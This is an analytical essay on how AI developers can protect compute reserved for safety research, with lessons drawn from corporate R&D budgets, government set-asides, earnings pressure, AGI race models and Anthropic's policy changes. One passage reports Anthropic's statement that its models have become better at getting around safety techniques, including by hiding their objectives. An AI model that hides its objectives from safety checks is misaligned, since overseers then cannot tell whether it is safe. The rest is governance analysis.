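A safety team with its own leader and goals can still lose its chips to a product launch. A developer can guard against this with a ring-fenced budget, money or compute that may go only to a named purpose. Companies have long protected new-product research this way, and governments have written protected shares into law and audited them. The audits suggest that a ring-fence can keep money flowing to a purpose for decades, but that it often raises total spending on that purpose by less than the protected amount.

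### Buckets and staff time in companies

Some companies divide their product development budget into "strategic buckets", for example one for improving existing products and one for radically new ones. Each project then competes only with others in its bucket. An engineer who proposes a new type of battery doesn't have to promise a quicker return than a colleague who can make the current battery 3 percent cheaper.

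Chao and Kavadias (2008), in *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio*, modelled how a firm should divide resources between radical work and small improvements. They found that the balance depends on how long the firm commits its resources and on the kind of uncertainty it faces. The firm should shift towards radical work if a product's performance depends on many unknown interactions, but towards small improvements if the conditions for success are likely to change. AI safety research has both problems, so the model doesn't determine how much of a safety budget should go to distant questions. The finding about commitment length does suggest that a developer should decide a ring-fence's size and duration together.

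Buckets can also let senior managers, who know what the company can afford, share a decision with project managers, who know which experiments are worth running. *Strategic Resource Allocation* (Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias, 2015) compared projects where senior managers set the resources with projects where they delegated that decision. Neither method was always best, but delegation worked better for more challenging projects. In theory, strategic buckets could produce the ideal allocation, but only if the firm penalizes project managers who fail. Such penalties can also lead the firm to narrow its projects or reject profitable ones. A developer should be wary of penalizing failure in safety research, where many ambitious experiments will fail however well the team runs them.

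Within a bucket, starting many projects and cancelling some later seems to work well. Klingebiel and Rammer (2014), in *Resource Allocation Strategy for Innovation Portfolio Management*, found that firms gained more from spreading their budget widely if they were selective at later stages. In an earlier version of the study, *Resource allocation flexibility for innovation performance*, funding more projects seemed to help more than giving each project more resources. A safety team with 100,000 chip-hours might give 2,000 to each of twenty projects and keep 60,000 for the best few. The team should keep the chips from cancelled projects, because otherwise it would lose compute every time it admitted that an idea had failed.

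Other companies protect people's time. 3M has long let technical staff spend about 15 percent of their working hours on projects of their own choosing, and it links the Post-it Note to this policy. Google's founders told investors in 2004 that they encouraged employees to spend 20 percent of their time on whatever they thought would most benefit the company, and that Google News began this way. The public evidence is mostly success stories like these, which don't show how many hours people took. Marissa Mayer, a former Google executive, later said that 20 percent time was really 120 percent time, because people did it on top of their normal jobs. Computing time is easier to protect in this respect, because chips that already run all day have no extra hours for safety work to be pushed into.

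### A legal share of US research budgets

The US government has reserved part of its research spending for small businesses since 1982. Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on research by people outside the government must set aside 3.2 percent of that spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies that spend at least $1 billion must set aside another 0.45 percent under a second programme, which funds partnerships between small businesses and research institutions. The two programmes awarded about $5 billion in the 2022 fiscal year.

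The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has repeatedly checked whether agencies spend the required share. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2014) found that eight of the eleven agencies in the main programme met the 2012 minimum of 2.6 percent, while the other three spent between 2.3 and 2.5 percent. From 2006 to 2011, only three agencies met the minimum every year. Results improved for a while, but *Analysis shows only four in 10 civilian agencies compliant* (Ballard, 2021) reported that most civilian agencies missed the minimum in 2018.

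Some of the misses arose because the law requires agencies to "expend" the minimum each year, while official guidance told them to "reserve" it. The Defense Department and the Department of Agriculture believed they complied if they eventually spent the money they had set aside. The Defense Department met the main programme's minimum in all six years from 2006 to 2011 by its own method, but in only two of them by GAO's.

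Agencies also disagreed with GAO about the denominator. Six left research out of their totals without fully listing or explaining the exclusions. The Transportation Department, for instance, gave no reason for leaving out research by its aviation and highway agencies. The Defense Department reported $2.7 billion less outside research for the smaller programme than for the main one, although the law defines the total the same way for both. This lowered its requirement by about $9.3 million.

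Three years later, GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2017) could not determine whether the Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency had complied, because neither had reported how much it committed to outside research. The Defense Department said it would have to ask more than ten offices for the figures.

An agency that tries to spend a required percentage can still fall short if its total spending turns out larger than expected. For 2015, the Department of Agriculture expected to spend $697 million on outside research and budgeted the required 2.9 percent, or $20.2 million, for small businesses. It spent $22.7 million on them, more than planned. But other programmes had carried over about $240 million from the year before, which raised the total and added about $6 million to the requirement, so the small-business share came to only 2.5 percent.

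One unit of the Commerce Department avoided this problem by basing its requirement on the previous year's spending. That wouldn't suit an AI developer whose compute doubles every six months, because 10 percent of last quarter's compute is only about 7 percent of this quarter's. But a developer, unlike a government agency, can log every job as it runs, so it can calculate the safety share every week and correct a shortfall before the quarter ends.

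### Relabelling in England's public health grant

In April 2013, England moved responsibility for many public health services, such as sexual health clinics and drug treatment, from the National Health Service to local councils. The councils received a ring-fenced grant of £2.7 billion for the first year. Meanwhile, their other government funding fell by 28 percent in real terms over the years covered by the 2010 Spending Review. According to the National Audit Office's *Public Health England's grant to local authorities* (2014), some public health directors reported pressure to use the grant for services that councils had previously paid for themselves, such as support for victims of domestic violence. Councils were free to do this if they also met their public health duties. The National Audit Office warned that total spending on public health might fall as a result.

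Sheffield, for example, cut 11 percent from most of the contracts it funded with the grant, according to *Raiding the public health budget* (Iacobucci, 2014), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ. The city used the roughly £3 million this freed for breastfeeding support, domestic abuse work and other services it had previously paid for from its general budget. The grant was about £30 million, so roughly a tenth of it replaced the city's own money.

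Gabriel Scally, a former regional director of public health, called such moves "robbing Peter to pay Paul". Sheffield's public health director, Jeremy Wight, replied that cuts to the general budget would otherwise have put these services at risk, and that the new use of the money could do more for people's health. Wight may be right, but the ring-fence still added about £3 million less to public health than its size suggested. John Middleton, the public health director in Sandwell, said he knew of no council that wasn't dipping into the grant.

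The government has since narrowed some of the rules. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Public health ring-fenced grant financial year 2026 to 2027* (2026) reserves minimum amounts of the £4.4 billion grant for drug and alcohol services and for helping people stop smoking. Councils should not use the smoking money to replace existing programmes in hospitals and maternity care. Each council's chief finance officer and public health director must both certify how the council used the grant, and the government can demand an outside audit or take money back.

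An AI developer could copy the inner minimums by protecting safety research separately from safeguard operations, so that the growing cost of monitoring AI agents can't use up the whole ring-fenced budget.

### Independent checks on mental health spending

England also protects mental health spending. The Mental Health Investment Standard, introduced in 2016, required the boards that plan local NHS services to increase this spending at least as fast as their overall funding grew. An independent accountant checked each board's claim to have complied.

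NHS England's *Assurance engagement of the mental health investment standard 2024/25* describes these checks. NHS England gives the accountant the board's spending target, which includes any shortfall from earlier years. The accountant traces a sample of the spending through the board's accounts to contracts and invoices, and checks that the board classifies services in the same way from year to year. Temporary funding doesn't count, so a board can't meet the standard with a one-off grant. These rules would suit a safety allocation well. Under them, a developer that started counting its misuse classifiers as safety research would also have to recalculate the previous year's figure.

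The checks had gaps and were slow. Accountants didn't have to ask whether different boards made the same assumptions, so two boards could both pass while counting different things. Sometimes the accountants couldn't reach a conclusion, as with the 2022/23 statement of NHS Mid and South Essex. NHS England set April 2026 as the deadline for reviewing spending in the year to March 2025, by which time boards had finished another financial year.

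In November 2025, the government redefined the standard itself so that mental health spending had to keep up only with inflation, according to the Centre for Mental Health's *Mental health at risk of missing out on funding after government changes* (2025). NHS England is also ending the independent reviews, and boards will instead confirm their compliance in their annual accounts.

As health secretary, Streeting (2026) forecast in *Health Investment*, a statement to Parliament, that every board would meet the standard in 2025–26. He also expected mental health's share of NHS spending to fall from 8.68 percent that year to 8.40 percent the next. Keeping the share constant would take about £500 million more. Streeting attributed the fall to investment in other services, some of which also help people with mental illness. Accounting may also explain part of the fall, because the new total includes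 some items the old one left out.

A developer could weaken a safety allocation in much the same way by replacing a promise to devote 10 percent of compute to safety with a promise never to reduce safety compute. The safety share could then shrink as total compute grew, as it could under OpenAI's pledge, which had a fixed base. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had kept its promise would report no problem.

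### How a protected 10 percent can add only 3 points

Sheffield could replace its own spending with the grant because money is fungible. Protected funds can free up money already being spent on the same purpose. Compute is fungible too. Suppose a developer uses 1 million chip-hours a week for research, and 70,000 of them already go to safety. The safety team uses 40,000, the group that trains new models uses 20,000 for release tests, and the group that builds AI agents uses 10,000 to develop monitors. The developer then announces a ring-fence of 10 percent, or 100,000 chip-hours a week.

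| Chip-hours a week | Before | Existing work moves inside the ring-fence | Existing work stays outside |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety work inside the ring-fence | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Safety work outside it | 70,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Capability research | 930,000 | 900,000 | 830,000 |
| Safety's share of research compute | 7% | 10% | 17% |

If the developer moves all its existing safety work inside the ring-fence, only 30,000 of the protected chip-hours are new. The safety share rises by 3 percentage points, although people may take the announcement to mean a gain of 10. Counting the release tests and monitors is accurate, because they are safety work. If the developer already gave safety 12 percent, a 10 percent ring-fence would add nothing, though it could still prevent a later cut.

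Moving the work can be sensible because it puts related projects under one budget. The developer just needs to publish the earlier figure, or baseline, and state its promise as a total. In this example, a developer that wanted to add 10 points would have to promise 17 percent of research compute for all safety work, wherever it takes place. Promising a total also stops managers from quietly cutting the work that remains outside the ring-fence.

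A rule against replacing existing spending is almost impossible to enforce without a baseline. From 2013, US agencies could use up to 3 percent of their small business research funds for extra administration, as long as the money added to their existing administrative spending instead of replacing it. Nine agencies reported spending $33.9 million under the scheme in 2015. But agencies generally didn't track their total administrative costs, so GAO couldn't calculate them, and nobody could have shown that all of the $33.9 million was additional.

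A developer can also manipulate a baseline by choosing a quarter with little safety work or by cutting safety work just before the baseline period begins. An average of the four quarters before anyone proposed the ring-fence would be harder to distort. England's health department had a simpler problem when it set up the public health grant. It had never routinely collected full figures on public health spending, so it had to work out what each area had been spending before it could decide how much to protect.

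### What ring-fences cost

A minimum can become a maximum. In 2012, eight of the eleven agencies in the US small business programme spent within 0.2 percentage points of the required 2.6 percent. Only the departments of Education and Homeland Security spent far more, about 4 percent each. This suggests that most agencies aimed for the legal figure rather than working out how much small business research they needed. It doesn't show that the minimum held spending down, because some of the eight would probably have spent less without the law. An AI developer that ring-fences 10 percent for safety research would still have to work out whether it should get 15 percent. Otherwise, managers could answer every request for more by pointing out that safety already has its share.

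Budgets that expire can also cause waste. A team that loses whatever it hasn't used by the end of the year has a reason to spend it, even on a poor project. The public health grant deals with this by letting councils carry unspent money forward in a protected reserve and forbidding them to spend before they have a real need.

Carrying money forward is also risky, because a reserve looks like money nobody needs. In June 2015, the Treasury took back £200 million of the public health grant partway through the year, according to The King's Fund's *Chickens coming home to roost* (2017). The Treasury based the cut on projected underspends, but the Local Government Association's *Public Health Funding* argues that councils had mostly planned these as part of multi-year programmes. Councils that saved for later projects could therefore end up worse off than if they had spent the money at once.

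A ring-fence can also keep money tied to a problem that has become less important. According to the consultancy Innosight, Intel was still devoting a third of its research spending to memory chips when they made up only 4 percent of its sales. Ordinary budgets can be nearly as rigid. McKinsey Quarterly reports that the third of companies that moved the most capital between their businesses over 15 years earned average annual shareholder returns 30 percent higher than the third that moved the least. Moving money may not have caused the higher returns, since successful companies may have had better places to put it. Still, a developer that fixed separate budgets for ten safety topics would probably regret it when a new model turned out to be unexpectedly good at hacking. It would do better to protect the total, set minimums for research and for safeguard operations, and let the safety lead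 move the rest between topics.

### Lending chips and getting them back

Unlike money, chip-hours can't be saved. If the safety team leaves a thousand chips idle on Tuesday, it can't use those hours on Wednesday. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would encourage the team to run pointless jobs, and a ban on sharing would leave expensive chips idle. It is better to let the team lend its unused hours to others and claim the same number back later.

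Suppose the safety team has 100,000 chip-hours a week but uses only 80,000 for nine weeks while it prepares a large experiment. Capability teams borrow the other 20,000 each week. By the tenth week they owe the safety team 180,000 chip-hours, so it can run an experiment that needs 280,000. The developer should record the debt in a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, so that a team can't borrow hours on new chips and return the same number on old ones. For long loans in a fast-growing company, it could require borrowers to return the same share of total compute rather than the same number of hours. A limit on the debt, perhaps one quarter's allocation, would keep the safety team's claim from growing so large that the company refuses to honour it.

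The developer should not treat a loan as proof that the safety share is too high. The English rules allow the government to reduce a council's grant after large and repeated underspends, which is reasonable if the council has no plan for the money. But a safety team might leave chips unused because it is short of staff or waiting for access to a new model. The developer should fix those problems before considering a smaller share.

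### Equal hardware and a place in the queue

Two teams with the same number of chip-hours may be able to do very different work. An experiment on a large model might need 500 closely connected chips for three days. A team that gets its hours on scattered chips, available only when nobody else wants them, can't run that experiment. OpenAI reportedly used its oldest hardware for the Superalignment team, which would have caused similar trouble even if the team had received more chip-hours.

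Safety research can also lose compute when its jobs have low priority. If more urgent jobs interrupt a safety experiment every six hours, and each interruption forces it to repeat an hour of work, the experiment wastes a sixth of its allocation. The developer still logs the full amount as safety research. A ring-fence should therefore give safety jobs the same mix of chips and the same place in the queue as capability research of similar size. The developer can check this by comparing how long the two kinds of job wait and how often they are interrupted.

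### Who may open the ring-fence

At OpenAI, the Superalignment team had to ask for flex compute, and senior managers responsible for the rest of the company's research could refuse. A ring-fence reverses this, so a product team that wants the safety team's chips for a launch has to ask for them. But that changes little if the head of the product line can approve the request.

The decision to lend out chips reserved for safety should belong jointly to the head of safety and someone whose targets don't depend on the launch, such as the chief financial officer or a board committee. Unless the head of safety has already offered the loan, it should have a written reason, a maximum length and a repayment date. In an emergency, such as an outage that threatens a hospital's AI service, the rule could let an engineer take the chips immediately for up to 72 hours, after which they return automatically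 unless both approvers agree to an extension. If product launches trigger three such emergencies in a quarter, the company has a planning problem and should rent more chips.

The developer also needs to decide what happens when the ring-fence comes up for renewal. The US small business research programmes lost their legal authority on 30 September 2025, without a vote to end them, while Congress debated reforms. The lapse froze billions of dollars of funding, according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026), and Congress didn't restore the programmes until April 2026. They now have authority until September 2031. A safety allocation should instead continue at the same percentage until the board votes to change it.

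## How pressure for results wears safety budgets down

A safety allocation can shrink even when everyone at the company supports it. For example, a manager might borrow two safety researchers for a month to fix a product, or the finance department might hold every team's budget steady while the business doubles. Each decision has a sensible reason, but nobody adds up the effects. Researchers have studied these pressures in other industries, often by counting injured workers, and several of the same pressures now apply to AI developers.

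### Effort follows what managers can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains what happens when someone has two tasks and the employer can measure only one of them well. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores will probably spend more time on the skills tested and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

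In a simple version of their model, a worker divides the day between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The employer pays a bonus for measured results on each. If an extra hour earns $10 on the first task and $9 on the second, the worker spends every hour on the first. The employer gets both tasks done only if the bonuses are equal. When the employer can't measure the second task, it can't pay a bonus for it, so any bonus for the first task draws effort away from the second. A fixed salary can then be the best contract, even though the first task is easy to measure. People on a salary still do a reasonable amount of work, and they have no financial reason to neglect the second task.

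A training team at an AI developer can show a benchmark score or a launch date, but a safety team often can't show that a disaster has become less likely. Holmström and Milgrom suggested putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which supports having a separate team for long-horizon safety research. But the executive who divides the chips between the teams is still responsible for both kinds of task, and so faces the same problem. Many safety researchers would choose their work without a bonus, but their motivation won't protect their compute if the executive's pay depends on revenue.

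The gap in measurability may also widen. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and warns that this could make it harder to tell whether a model is aligned (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

### Earnings forecasts and workplace injuries

Every three months, investors compare a public company's profit with analysts' forecasts, and even a small miss can sharply lower its share price. eBay's fell 22 percent after it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

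Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 finance executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if the delay cost the company some value. Spending cuts are tempting because accountants usually record this spending as an expense immediately, so each dollar saved adds a dollar to the current quarter's pre-tax profit, while the benefits the company gives up would have come later.

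The executives were describing what they would do, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) looked for effects on safety in US injury records. OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at other firms, a difference of one extra injury for every 216 workers. The sample had 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces owned by 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

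Firms that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that just met them. Bad management is therefore an unlikely explanation for the injuries, since badly managed firms should miss their forecasts more often. Among firms that just met their forecasts, injuries were higher where workers produced more or where the firm had cut discretionary spending. Caskey and Ozel couldn't observe safety budgets directly, but the pattern is consistent with firms rushing workers and spending less on training.

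The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Outside scrutiny can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms with more analyst coverage, and managers there were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Both findings can be true, because analysts can discourage neglect of safety over the years while a forecast just within reach encourages it for a quarter.

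An AI developer that has already committed to paying for its chips saves little by leaving them idle, so to raise its profit much it has to use them to serve customers. At Anthropic's average of at least $6.70 in revenue per dollar of customer compute, a developer that was $100 million short of its revenue forecast could close the gap by moving $15 million of compute from safety research to customers. The next dollar of compute would probably earn less than the average, but the temptation would still be considerable. The developer may also see no effect from postponing an experiment on deception for years, while a factory that neglects safety sees injuries fairly soon.

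### When cash or chips run short

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with company accounts to study whether firms have more injuries when they are short of money. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the following year rose by about 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries were related to debt in the previous two years but not to current or later debt, so the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing.

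Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. They therefore studied three events that suddenly changed some firms' cash flow: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the 2007–08 financial crisis, and large oil price swings. For each event, they compared affected firms with similar unaffected ones. The results imply that a firm with one standard deviation more cash flow would have roughly 8 to 12 percent fewer injuries. Other differences between the firms could explain any one of these results, but the three events affected largely different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain them all.

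Workplace safety spending, like exploration, is easy to cut because its returns are late and uncertain. Most companies don't track how much they spend on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. US investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

An earlier study found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that firms short of money may cut spending in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule an inspector checks. An AI developer could do the same by passing every required release test while letting its safety research on future models shrink.

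The comparison with cash-poor firms doesn't fit the richest developers. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It could easily pay for more safety researchers, but it has no idle chips, and it pays significantly more for compute bought at short notice than under long contracts. Its safety teams are therefore more likely to run short of chips than of money.

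### Going public

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a share offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The best evidence on how a listing changes research comes from Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015).

Bernstein compared companies that completed an initial public offering (IPO) with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. Comparing companies before and after they went public would have been misleading, because many go public soon after a breakthrough, when their research would probably have become less impressive anyway. A company might also withdraw because its research was going badly, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq in the two months after each application. A falling market leads some companies to cancel an IPO, but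 two months of share prices should have little direct effect on the quality of a company's patents five years later. The sample covered companies that applied between 1985 and 2003 and included nearly 40,000 patents, according to Stanford GSB (2013).

Companies that went public produced as many patents as before, but later patents cited those patents about 40 percent less, which suggests that the companies had moved to more conventional projects. Key inventors were more likely to leave, and the work of those who stayed became less original. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms, whose patents accounted for almost a third of their total over the next five years. *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015) describes a study with a similar result, in which newly public firms introduced more innovations but less groundbreaking ones.

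A safety team could likewise publish as many papers as before but choose topics more likely to yield results. A developer would also find it hard to buy the research it had stopped doing, since few outside firms can study how to control its unreleased models. Still, Bernstein (2012) cautions in *IPOs and Innovation* that the results don't show that IPOs are bad for innovation overall. Going public gives companies money, and inventors who leave may start something useful elsewhere.

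Anthropic's filing reports results and commitments that could put pressure on its managers. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, though it would have made a profit without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. A developer with such commitments has to keep growing to pay for them.

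Bernstein found some evidence that managers of newly public firms choose conventional projects because they worry about their careers. Anthropic's founders have less reason than those managers to fear dismissal after a bad quarter because, according to Mowshowitz, they will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Managers below them may still have sales targets to meet. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target.

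Staff may also leave because they have become rich. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, reports that the listing would make the average employee worth over $40 million and at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more. Some experienced safety researchers may then retire or start their own organisations. But people with that much money can also afford to resign in protest, unlike the OpenAI staff who stayed anonymous partly to protect their shares.

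### Flat budgets in a growing business

A company can weaken a safety programme by keeping its budget flat while the risks grow. In October 2024, TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian banking group, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges that included money laundering and failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. The US Justice Department said executives had enforced a "flat cost paradigm" that barred budgets from rising year to year, even though the bank's profits and risks had grown significantly.

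The bank's system for spotting suspicious transactions stayed essentially the same from 2014 to 2022, despite repeated warnings from regulators and the bank's own auditors. It left out most cheques and all domestic electronic transfers between bank accounts. From January 2018 to April 2024, about 92 percent of the bank's transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank agreed to pay $1.8 billion to settle the Justice Department's case.

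Safeguard operations at an AI developer could fail in the same way. Suppose a monitoring team has the budget to check a million agent actions a day, and the agents go from taking one million actions a day to four million. With the same budget, the team can check only a quarter of them, or half if better software halves the cost of each check.

The comparison fits safety research less well, because its workload doesn't grow with use. US law also required TD Bank to monitor its transactions, and prosecutors could later show what the bank had missed, whereas a developer whose safety research falls behind its models may not have broken any law.

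### A race in which each company chooses its own safety spending

Competition gives a developer another reason to cut safety, even if its managers ignore the stock market. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their model works roughly like this:

1. Each company has a limited amount of resources to divide between speed and safety.
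2. Spending on speed makes a company more likely to reach AGI first. Spending on safety slows it down but makes a catastrophe less likely.
3. Being first is worth a great deal, while a catastrophe hurts every company, whoever causes it.
4. Each company chooses the split that suits it best, given what its rivals are doing.

When more companies join the race, each moves resources from safety to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

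A much simpler invented version shows why a company finds it hard to hold back. Two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the two companies' total spending on speed. If the winner spent a fraction *x* of its resources on speed, its AI causes a disaster with probability *x*, and the prize is then worth nothing. When its rival spends a fraction *y* on speed, a company can therefore expect

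100 × *x* / (*x* + *y*) × (1 − *x*)

billion dollars. The first fraction is its chance of winning, and the second part is its chance of avoiding disaster if it does. Each company does best by spending a third of its resources on speed when the other does the same. In the table, the first company commits to a certain level of speed, and the second then chooses its own best reply, except in the last row, where a rule binds both.

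| Share of resources spent on speed | First company expects | Second company expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both choose 33% | $33 billion | $33 billion | 33% |
| First commits to 28%, second replies with 32% | $34 billion | $36 billion | 30% |
| First commits to 10%, second replies with 23% | $27 billion | $54 billion | 19% |
| A rule holds both to 10% | $45 billion | $45 billion | 10% |

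If the first company holds back a little, it recovers what it gives up, because its rival slows down as well. Holding back much more makes the world safer but costs the first company $6 billion and gives its rival $21 billion. Both companies would prefer the rule. Without it, each company would spend 40 percent on speed if there were three companies and 47 percent if there were ten.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' full model, credible commitments can also help. If one company convinces its rivals that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. But once there are enough companies, they keep racing even when reaching AGI would do them more harm than good on average. A company that quit would still suffer from a catastrophe that someone else caused, so it might as well stay in and try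 to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race between three developers. When they race, they get through the takeoff period of Gan's single-developer model in 18 months, again with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed the common rule that was best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1 percent. If each developer gave a quarter of its compute to safety but the race had no limit, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent. These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that reserving compute for safety reduces the risk much less when developers remain free to race.

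Other models give more reason for hope. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. They race when the risk of disaster is low, but racing no longer makes sense for either of them once the risk is high enough. At risk levels in between, they could end up either racing or holding back. Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest AI models, because one can build a larger lead before the other responds. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), companies may also delay a launch to learn from their rivals' experience.

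There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants repeatedly choose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. People were more likely to choose the risky kind after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to encourage it. These findings, from 338 participants, were exploratory, and the data didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

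### Anthropic's pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic instead promised "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", whose goals it publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense to the company when competitors might press ahead.

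*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. He also lists choices that he says required large sacrifices from the company, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, but says that limits on the speed of progress need coordination with them.

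A company in the race model that cared about safety would behave this way, because a rule that binds everyone puts it at less of a disadvantage than restraining itself alone. A company that cared only about profit might say the same things, so we can't infer Anthropic's motives from the argument. The new policy also didn't cut any safety team's compute, and Anthropic announced it openly, unlike the slow losses through budgets and queues. But a developer could apply the same reasoning to its safety share. If it gives safety 10 percent of its research compute and its closest rival gives 3 percent, managers can argue at every budget review that the difference is helping the rival win.

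### Warning signs

Staff, directors and auditors can look for a shrinking safety allocation before it shows up in an annual figure. Six signs are worth tracking every month, though each can have a harmless cause.

| Warning sign | What to record | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| More denied requests | Share of requests for compute and model access refused, for safety and capability teams | The proposals were weak |
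| Longer queues | Typical wait and number of interruptions for jobs of similar size | A short rush before a release |
| Older hardware | Type and age of the chips each team uses | Small experiments don't need new chips |
| Unfilled posts | How long safety posts stay open, and how many staff are on loan elsewhere | Few people have the right skills |
| Shifting definitions | This year's safety total under last year's definition | A new kind of work had no category |
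| Safety growing more slowly than the company | Growth in safety compute, staff and spending beside growth in the company's totals | One large training run raised the total |

The last sign, a falling share, is the easiest to miss because the safety budget is still rising. If a developer's research compute doubles in six months and its safety compute grows by half, safety's share falls from 6 percent to 4.5, though the developer can truthfully announce a 50 percent increase. Changing definitions can hide the fall, just as relabelling other work as safety can hide a fall in safety work within a ring-fenced budget.

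One bad month means little, but if safety jobs wait longer than similar capability jobs for two quarters in a row and managers also refuse more safety requests, the board should ask who made those decisions and what the company gained from them. Researchers will usually notice first, so they need a way to report problems that doesn't go through the manager who refused their requests.

A company should be careful about tying bonuses to these measures, for the reason Holmström and Milgrom gave. A manager whose bonus depends on refusing fewer requests can discourage people from making them. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, might have stopped asking after enough refusals. An auditor who looked only at the request log would mistake the drop in refusals for an improvement. Once a quarter, someone outside the management chain should ask safety researchers which experiments they wanted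 to run but didn't bother to propose.

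## Making the allocation believable to outsiders

Even if a developer chooses a sensible safety share, ring-fences it and uses all of it as promised, outsiders have reason to doubt the announcement, because a developer that plans to break its promise can publish the same one. To be believed, a developer must let outsiders check the allocation and must give up some of its freedom to change it.

### What makes a promise credible

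The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that the best plan to announce can stop being the best plan to carry out later. A developer might sincerely promise in January to give safety 10 percent of its research compute, and the promise reassures regulators and attracts staff. By September the developer already has those benefits, and a late training run needs chips. Anyone who foresees this will give the promise little weight.

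A promise is more credible if it is specific enough for people to agree on what would break it, if they would notice a breach, if the breach would be expensive, and if the developer can't quietly rewrite the terms. The second and third conditions work together. If *G* is what the developer gains by breaking its promise, *p* is the chance that outsiders find out and *L* is what it loses if they do, it has a reason to keep the promise when

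*p* × *L* > *G*

Suppose a developer has promised safety research $400 million of compute a quarter, and moving half of it to capability research would be worth $200 million to the developer. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of finding out, getting caught has to cost the developer more than $2 billion to deter the move. If audits raise the chance to 80 percent, a cost of just over $250 million is enough. OpenAI's 2023 pledge met none of the four conditions. It had no schedule, outside check or penalty, and executives restated it in broader terms a year later.

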